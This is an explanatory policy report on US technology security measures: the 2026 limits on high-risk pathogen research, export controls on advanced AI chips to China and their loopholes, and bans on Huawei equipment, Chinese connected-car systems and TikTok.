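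Most earlier policies focused on listed pathogens or those that might cause a pandemic. The new policy (United States Government, 2026) covers any microorganism that can harm people, animals, plants or equipment. It bars federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if they "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct one. If an experiment only might produce such an outcome, a new independent review body must confirm that it falls outside the ban. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

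Researchers cannot tell from the ban's list of outcomes alone whether an experiment is forbidden, because under a footnote officials must weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm when they decide what the definition covers. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to deter infectious disease research in general. Both comments appear in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. According to the same report, officials halted 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some studies of antibodies.

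Those projects were still paused in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that they would stay paused until the agency had issued guidance and the review body existed. The policy gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another. The earlier deadline passed on 17 November, and a week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed no NIH guidance. By then some scientists had waited about seventeen months to learn whether the government considered their work dangerous.

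### Laboratories without grants

The funding rules do little to restrict a company that pays for its own experiments. Under the July 2026 policy, an institution that takes federal money for life sciences must also report any privately funded work of the relevant kind. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and warned that refusing may hurt its chances of getting federal money later. According to the policy itself, stopping all such research would require a new statute. Epstein thinks new regulations under existing law might be enough.

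A grant condition is easy to impose because nobody has a right to a grant and an official can decline to fund an experiment without proving it would hurt anyone. This helps explain why the government keeps using grant conditions even where they leave an obvious gap. In November 2026 the White House tightened the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which a customer could use to build a pathogen, but again only for buyers with federal research money. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, urges Congress to extend the rule to every supplier in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Bills to do this were pending in both chambers.

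### What either side could measure

Supporters of the ferret experiments say the work showed which kinds of mutation could let H5N1 spread through the air, so that health officials know what to look for in birds and patients. Seven of the eight specialists whom congressional auditors interviewed for GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) agreed that research of this kind had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. GAO found no agreement on how far such research had led to vaccines or treatments. It had little evidence to draw on, since its literature search found eleven relevant publications, of which seven were commentaries and only two were research articles.

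The risks were no easier to measure. GAO found broad agreement that an enhanced virus could cause a pandemic if it escaped or someone released it, but that agreement did not establish how likely a pandemic was. In 2014 a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail such experiments until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the work was safe and essential, and that its results were too unpredictable for an accurate comparison of risks and benefits. Unpredictable results do make the benefits hard to estimate, but they also weaken the group's claim that the work was worth the risk. Nobody has shown that the published papers helped an attacker, but a few years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety when even the critics expected such a disaster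 to be rare.

Restrictions may do harm that is just as hard to see. H5N1 later spread among American dairy cattle. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, a 2025 scientific review, argues that cautious oversight and public hostility were deterring researchers from studying how the virus might adapt to people. The review does not count the abandoned experiments, and virologists have an interest in lighter rules. Still, regulators who see only submitted proposals cannot know what researchers decided not to propose.

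Ordinary laboratory safety rules could have dealt with much of this danger. They set out how scientists should contain a pathogen and report an accident, and a funder worried only about leaks could refuse to support an experiment that no laboratory could do safely enough. The 2014 pause could be justified without supposing that anyone meant harm. But safety rules do not address the risk that a reader will repeat a published experiment somewhere else, and that fear brought the ferret papers to the biosecurity board. Security framing led officials to ask whether some results should be published at all, though both countries eventually allowed publication.

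The 2025 order and the 2026 policy added a different kind of security measure by cutting off research in countries of concern. This may keep American money out of laboratories that American officials cannot inspect, but it does nothing to prevent an accident at a laboratory in Wisconsin. NIH is also revising its laboratory safety rules through a public consultation, and NIH (2026) proposes to extend them from genetic engineering to biological hazards generally. Those rules, too, would apply only to institutions that NIH supports. A separate federal law covers anyone who holds listed pathogens, with or without a grant, but it mainly regulates who has them and how they handle them, and deals much less with whether an experiment is worth the risk.

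## Advanced chips: the controls on China since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful computer chips and the machines that make them. Officials set the threshold by how fast a chip could calculate, as they had for whole computers in the 1990s. They also had an advantage their predecessors lacked, because a few companies dominated several steps in making an advanced chip.

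### Where the supply chain narrows

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the technology. The first chokepoint in the chip supply chain is design. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips used to train AI models but owns no chip factory. Its chips are made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which produces about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips.

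TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The previous generation of machines uses light of 193 nanometres. A factory can make fairly advanced chips on the older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, so production is slower and fewer chips work.

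The Dutch government has not let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, a policy that began in 2019 under American pressure. Washington has more direct power over TSMC. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law covers some goods made abroad if their makers used American technology, and TSMC's factories use a lot of American equipment. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

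China could still buy older Dutch and Japanese machines, so Washington needed both governments to cooperate. They tightened their equipment controls in 2023, giving the United States the kind of allied support it never had for limits on encryption.

### What officials had seen and what they predicted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) based its published reasons for the 2022 rule partly on what China was already doing and partly on forecasts. It wrote that advanced computers "are being used by the PRC for its military modernization efforts", and mentioned nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, signals intelligence and the surveillance of citizens. It also wrote that advanced chips "could contribute to" weapons of mass destruction, and cited an American intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

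The public evidence of existing misuse came largely from earlier blacklistings. Officials pointed to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. Four of them had been involved with supercomputers "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", according to a 2015 finding. None of this evidence showed that the newly controlled AI chips had improved a particular weapon.

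The observed conduct would have justified banning sales to known military users. Officials extended the control to the whole country because China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, a policy called military-civil fusion, so it is hard for a seller to know where a chip will end up. They set a presumption of denial for most licence applications. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the President's national security adviser, had given a broader reason, saying that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

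The rule also limited China's ability to make its own chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, suppliers needed a licence to equip a Chinese factory that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips beyond set technical limits. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while officials would judge those for foreign-owned factories case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help an advanced Chinese factory, even if the equipment came from another country.

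In August 2022, two months before the October rule, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million in sales that quarter was at risk. For the October rule, officials set aside the 2018 procedure for emerging technologies, which includes a public comment period, citing an "urgent need" to counter China. The equipment controls took effect on the day they were announced, and the public could comment afterwards.

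### The formula and the chips designed around it

The 2022 rule rated a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's rating by quoting its speed at a different bit length.

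A chip needed a licence if its rating was at least 4,800 and it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The transfer speed mattered because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results. The A100 met both conditions, with a transfer speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia then made the A800 for China. It calculated as fast as the A100 but transferred data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second, which took it outside the rule. Nvidia modified the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. Chinese companies could legally buy both chips for about a year.

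In October 2023 Commerce dropped the data-transfer condition. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) described this as one of several changes meant to close loopholes in the first rule. Any data centre chip rated at 4,800 or more now needed a licence, as did some rated between 2,400 and 4,800. Commerce also began dividing a chip's rating by its area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from assembling a powerful system from many small, dense chips that each fell below the main limit.

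Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its rating is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. The chip's area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9 per square millimetre, below the nearest limit of 3.2.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations × bits | Rating | Data transfer (gigabytes a second) | Treatment for China |
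|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 989 × 16 | about 15,800 | 900 | Presumption of denial until January 2026 |

The H20 was slow at arithmetic but moved data in and out of memory faster than the H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a finished AI model can answer users' questions, so the H20 was better at running models than its rating implied. The old MTOPS limits on computers had the same weakness. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day," but the government did not control the H20 until April 2025.

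### A worldwide limit that never applied

A chip sold legally in one country can then be shipped to another. In its last days, the Biden administration therefore issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025), it aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while allowing large chip clusters in countries and companies that accepted security conditions. It also controlled some model weights.

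The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could keep buying chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes still faced a presumption that export licences would be denied. Most remaining countries, among them India, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states, would each have had an allowance of 790 million rating points through 2027. An H100 is worth about 15,800 points, so the allowance came to roughly 50,000 H100s.

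Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the national limit, and a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allowance. American cloud companies could build more abroad than the limit allowed if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country from the middle group.

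Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the date by which companies generally had to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies had objected to losing sales, and countries in the middle group had objected to their classification. The rule was unusually demanding of friendly governments for a security measure, because they had to accept a limit based on what others might do with chips on their territory.

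The withdrawal left a gap because Commerce had moved some older restrictions into the rule it was no longer enforcing. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that Chinese companies' operations outside China could obtain advanced chips for about a year, in unknown numbers. On 31 May 2026 Commerce issued guidance that firms headquartered in China needed a licence wherever they operated. Officials presented this as a clarification. According to Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026), they said the requirement dated from 2023 and had never lapsed. The guidance did not require anyone to switch off chips already installed.

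### Licences in return for revenue

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or data-transfer speed. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD, another American chipmaker, would give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology, and described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended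 in October 2025.

The next exemption covered Nvidia's H200, whose rating is nearly seven times the H20's. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee, as Pillsbury recounts. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China and elsewhere.

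In January 2026 Commerce put the policy into a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now decide case by case on chips rated below 21,000 with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, is just under the first limit. This time the government appears to have drawn the line above products it had already decided to allow.

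Several of the conditions protect American customers. An exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any order in the United States or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. Its shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American users. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data centre contractor Introl, puts the maximum at 900,000 chips, twice China's expected output for 2026. The regulation sets no fixed number, and the maximum depends on how many H200s Nvidia sells in the United States. Other conditions, aimed at misuse, require the buyer to screen its customers and the exporter to list users in China, Russia and several other countries who will use the chips remotely.

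An independent laboratory must also test samples from each shipment in the United States, so the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to enter the country before going on to China. Applications to ship the same chips to China from anywhere else still faced a presumption of denial (Covington, 2026). The day after Commerce released the regulation, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, with exemptions for those going to American data centres. The government could then collect its share as the chips passed through.

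### Renting the chips instead

A company in Shanghai can train a model by renting time on a chip in Malaysia and sending its data there over the internet. For years this was generally lawful, because the chip stayed where the exporter said it would.

Commerce closed much of that route in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million rating points at one data centre or a linked group, equal to about 760 H200s. That is a small cluster by 2026 standards, so the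 rule also covers computing projects much smaller than the largest training projects.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials exempted the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. They also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters can still supply their own data centres there if the exporter files reports. The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the government abandoned it.

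The stated reasons were mostly forecasts. Officials wrote that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities", citing better weapons and cyber-espionage as examples. The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments due by 19 January 2027.

A scandal over Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, helps explain the timing. American investigators had suspected since 2024 that it was sending Nvidia chips to restricted destinations. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that officials inspected the company in June 2025. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to it the same month. The case became a political problem when the news site The Information reported that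 long-standing ties between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, and Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed, had enabled more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments promised to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the new rule the first policy response to the affair. But officials had been working on it for some time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Commerce seemed reluctant to take credit. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed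 it to act. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. The government had security powers that let it act without public comment, but it left a known gap open until the gap became embarrassing.

### Congress tries to take back the decision

Congress responded to the sales by trying to limit the President's discretion. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the wider bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

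The chip measures advanced again on 3 December, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), Scott's was the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the three bills to the defense bill. Congress had not passed the combined bill by 4 December.

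The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies to align their equipment controls with American ones. Within a year of becoming law, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The Commerce Department could choose internet-based location checks or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company expecting an inspector could move its illegal chips in time. She writes as a layperson, but nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for the same reason.

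### What the controls cost American suppliers

Economists led by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied how American suppliers fared when the US government put their Chinese customers on an export-control list. In the weeks around a listing, affected suppliers lost about 2.5% of their market value, or $130 billion in total, relative to what the wider market would have predicted. Their profits and employment also fell, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced their Chinese customers with buyers at home or in allied countries. The listings covered many technologies, so the total does not isolate the effect of the chip rules, and share prices reflect what investors expected at the time.

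Nvidia estimated that, on top of the $4.5 billion write-off, the H20 ban would cost it about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. These losses were large but did not cripple the company. Its revenue for the year to January 2025 was $130.5 billion, nearly five times the figure of two years earlier, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply.

At first, makers of chip equipment sold more to China. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, as Chinese factories stocked up on older machines that they could still buy legally but feared losing access to. These purchases weakened the controls, because some of the machines can make fairly advanced chips through repeated exposures.

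The latest rule has affected cloud companies most quickly. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of figures from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in about the first two weeks of the rule. Some of the delayed contracts may go ahead once the data centres get licences.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese ones

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They worked from press reports, sellers' claims and court cases, so the range is wide.

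SemiAnalysis gives a much higher estimate. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis believes that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. An H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be about a million H100s. The total may cover several years and several kinds of chip, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict. Even if the true total is only half the higher estimate, smuggling supplied a large part of China's AI computing power.

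China's own chip production grew from a low base. In 2023 Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on older lithography machines. Many American officials had expected this to take longer. The method works less well for large AI chips. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's best AI chips worked when they came off the production line, up from 20% a year earlier.

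In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official who supports the controls, estimated that Huawei's 2025 output had about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. He expected that share to fall to 2% by 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster and Huawei lacked the advanced memory that the United States had restricted in December 2024.

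Huawei has partly compensated by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period, but uses about four times as much electricity. The cluster builders of the 1990s got round speed limits in much the same way, but they could buy as many processors as they liked, while Huawei depends on a production line that is short of equipment and produces many defective chips.

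### A lead, or a push towards self-sufficiency

Supporters say the controls gave the United States a lead. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese AI models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch combined scores from many tests and measured how long China's best model took to match each American advance. Some Chinese developers also blame the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

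DeepSeek is also the critics' favourite example. It trained the model behind its international success in early 2025 on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to fall outside the first rule. The controls clearly made training harder, and DeepSeek's engineers reduced the difficulty by writing special software to cope with the chips' slower data transfer. But the H800 was nearly as good as the H100, and the government banned the H800 only in a later rule, so DeepSeek's success does not show that chips hardly matter.

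The seven-month gap is weak evidence for either side. American companies had more money and had started earlier, so they would probably have led without any controls. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones and learn from published research. A small gap might mean that the controls failed, or that China would otherwise have caught up. Epoch's comparison also leaves out the harm that officials named in October 2022, better Chinese weapons, for which there is no public measurement.

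Critics say the controls sped up China's shift to domestic chips by giving Chinese designers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. This is plausible, and American satellite rules similarly helped European manufacturers. But the Chinese government had wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan called for China to make most of its own components. The controls changed private companies' behaviour more than the government's. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to use worse domestic chips, but the controls gave them reason to worry that Washington would cut off the better foreign ones.

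The H20 provided a rough test of the substitution argument. If American restrictions had been the main reason for China's drive towards self-sufficiency, relaxing them should have weakened it. Instead, when Washington lifted the ban on the chip, Chinese officials told companies not to buy it. By then, however, Washington had reversed its policy on the H20 twice in four months, and Beijing may have concluded that no American supplier was dependable.

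The equipment controls are easier to defend than the chip controls on this point. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can turn to Huawei, but Huawei's manufacturer has no equivalent replacement for an extreme ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government reportedly hoped for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely.

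### What a price does to a security claim

The administration had a security argument for selling the H200. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei loses customers, and Nvidia earns money to design the next generation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the sales as a way "to strengthen national security". This returns to the older policy that Sullivan had rejected, in which the United States sells chips it has already surpassed and keeps a lead of about a generation.

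That argument might justify a licence, but not charging for one. A chip is just as useful for designing a missile after the seller has paid the Treasury 25%, and if that danger was small enough to accept, the government had little reason to forbid the sale in the first place. A fee could make sense if it were meant to discourage marginal sales or pay for enforcement, but the administration justified it mainly as a good deal for the country. An official statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* predicted that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

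The arrangement is also legally awkward, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control statute forbids fees for processing licence applications. Collecting the money as an import tariff avoids the most obvious conflict with both. Someone could still challenge the arrangement in court, but the companies with the clearest right to sue wanted the licences.

Selling exemptions also makes the next forecast of harm less believable. The Commerce Department can restrict chips quickly because Congress and the courts largely trust it to judge a danger that outsiders cannot check. Once it has treated a chip as a threat and then as a source of revenue, with little new public evidence about what China does with such chips, outsiders have more reason to suspect that the next restriction is meant to be bargained away. Allied governments have the same reason for doubt, because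 the MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to give up more equipment sales to China while the US government takes a quarter of the value of the chips it lets Nvidia sell there.

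## Telecom equipment, TikTok and connected cars: banning products for what a foreign state might do

Since 2019 Washington has added to its export controls a set of rules that keep a foreign rival's technology out of the United States. Officials applying these rules consider who made a product and whether a foreign government could force the maker to spy through it or sabotage it, whereas export licensing officers consider who will receive a chip and what they will do with it. A product can fail the newer test even if it works perfectly and its maker has never misbehaved.

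Officials make this argument mostly about China, whose laws require companies to "assist or cooperate" with the state's intelligence work. They reason that a Chinese company's promise not to spy is not credible, because the company could not keep it if Beijing ordered it to spy. The argument establishes that China could give such an order, but not whether it would find doing so worthwhile.

### The 2019 order

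On 15 May 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign information technology. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block dealings in foreign property after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat. His order let the Commerce Secretary ban a transaction, or a class of them, if the technology came from a company that a "foreign adversary" owned, controlled or could direct.

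The Secretary also has to find one of three dangers: an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure, or an "unacceptable risk" to national security. The third could describe almost anything. Commerce later listed the adversaries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The order applies only to technology with a foreign connection, though in 2026 the Pentagon used separate supply-chain powers against Anthropic, an American AI company.

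The order did not mention Huawei, which makes telephone network equipment, phones and AI chips. But WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities, told its members that concern about Huawei had "undoubtedly contributed" to the order.

### Paying to remove Huawei

Congress had barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment in 2018, and the day after the 2019 order Commerce put the company on the Entity List, which cut it off from American suppliers. Equipment already in use was harder to deal with. Small, mostly rural telephone companies had installed it because it was cheap. In June 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) formally designated Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, as security risks, which barred carriers from spending federal telephone subsidies on their products. A law passed that March had required the FCC to reimburse smaller carriers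 for removing the equipment.

The American government never published proof that Huawei had spied through these networks. British officials, who had inspected Huawei's software for years at a special centre, reported in 2019 that it contained serious defects but that they did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. Any competent hacker can exploit poorly written software, but that would be a reason to set standards for every supplier.

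In 2020 carriers told the FCC that replacing the equipment could cost more than $1.87 billion, according to *FCC*, a trade press report from Telecompetitor. The FCC eventually approved cost estimates totaling $4.98 billion. Congress had provided only $1.9 billion and did not authorize the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. For about four years, carriers kept running equipment the government had called a threat to national security, partly because the government had not fully funded its replacement.

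Most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) lists 53 of 126 projects as completed by mid-June. Officials had approved $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May. Most of the other carriers received extensions, and about 35% of those reporting said they had trouble getting replacement equipment. Bad weather and a shortage of workers also delayed some of them.

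### Cars that nobody had attacked

Commerce could avoid most of these removal costs with cars, because Chinese brands sold almost no passenger cars in the United States. Modern cars carry modems, cameras and microphones, and send data to their manufacturers. In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), which bans Chinese and Russian technology from the hardware and software that let a car communicate by radio, and from the software that lets it drive itself.

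The software bans start with model year 2027 and the hardware bans with model year 2030. Manufacturers with close enough ties to China or Russia may not sell new cars containing such systems from model year 2027, and BIS applies this even to cars built in the United States. Importers and manufacturers must certify each year that they comply.

Officials did not point to any attack carried out through a Chinese or Russian car part. They acknowledged that many of the risks were "forward-looking" and said they wanted to act before either country could exploit them. They relied on related evidence. China had planted malicious software in American infrastructure networks, which suggested that it was preparing for sabotage. Security researchers had also broken into one car's communications system by disturbing its processor's voltage, and could then manipulate the car's acceleration and read private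 data. That experiment showed that someone who controls the system can do a lot of damage, but it was not evidence that any supplier had tried to do so.

One commenter on the draft called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian firms had good reason not to provoke a conflict. The Bureau replied that the strategic benefit of an attack might outweigh the harm to the attacker. This is plausible in a war over Taiwan, for example, when disabling American cars might be worth losing every future export, but much less plausible in peacetime. The Bureau did not estimate how likely either situation was.

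The fear about data was less hypothetical. The Bureau accepted that some manufacturers might already be sending vehicle data abroad, and agreed with comments that companies linked to China were collecting such data from cars in the United States. It did not publicly show what Chinese intelligence had done with any of the data.

The rule went through two rounds of public comment, which is unusual for a security measure. The Bureau asked 35 questions in March 2024 and published a draft in September. It had first considered six systems. After carmakers and others urged it to narrow the plan, it dropped three (operating systems, driver assistance and battery management) and merged two others into the category of communication systems. It also left out lidar, the laser sensors some cars use to measure distance, though it thought Chinese lidar was a risk too. The department kept some of the flexibility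 of export control, since it may send a company an "is informed" notice that a particular activity needs permission.

GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) gives the official estimate of the connected vehicles rule's cost as $160 million to $250 million a year. The Bureau described the benefit as a reduced chance of catastrophic attack but did not quantify it. The Trump administration let the Biden rule take effect on 17 March 2025, as Gibson Dunn's *BIS Connected Vehicles Rule Effective as of March 17, 2025* (2025) recorded.

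### How TikTok reached the Supreme Court

TikTok, an app for sharing short videos, was much harder to restrict than a car modem because 170 million Americans used it to express themselves and hear from others. Its parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China, where it developed the app's recommendation algorithm. In August 2020 Trump tried to ban dealings with ByteDance under IEEPA, the law he had used for the 2019 technology order. Federal courts blocked the ban because IEEPA does not let a president restrict personal communications or the exchange of information.

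He also ordered ByteDance to sell the American business. The Biden administration paused that dispute and spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating safeguards with the company, but officials decided its proposals were inadequate. In April 2024 Congress passed a law, by 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

The law forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance had made a "qualified divestiture". Using the app remained legal. For a divestiture to qualify, the President had to find that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app and that its American operation had no continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. A company that broke the law faced fines of up to $5,000 per user, the journalist Charlie Savage reported.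 With 170 million users, that comes to as much as $850 billion.

The government defended the law by arguing that China might force ByteDance to hand over Americans' personal data and might secretly change which videos Americans saw. TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment.

### The Court's reasoning

The Supreme Court decided *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, a day after Commerce published the connected-car rule. The first question was whether a law about who owns a company restricts speech at all. The justices assumed so without deciding the point. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have ruled that it did.

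They then had to choose how strictly to review the law. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny requires that a law advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The appeals court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law.

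The Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny because the law applied to TikTok whatever its videos contained, so TikTok could not escape the ban by changing them. The goal of protecting users' data also had nothing to do with anyone's opinions.

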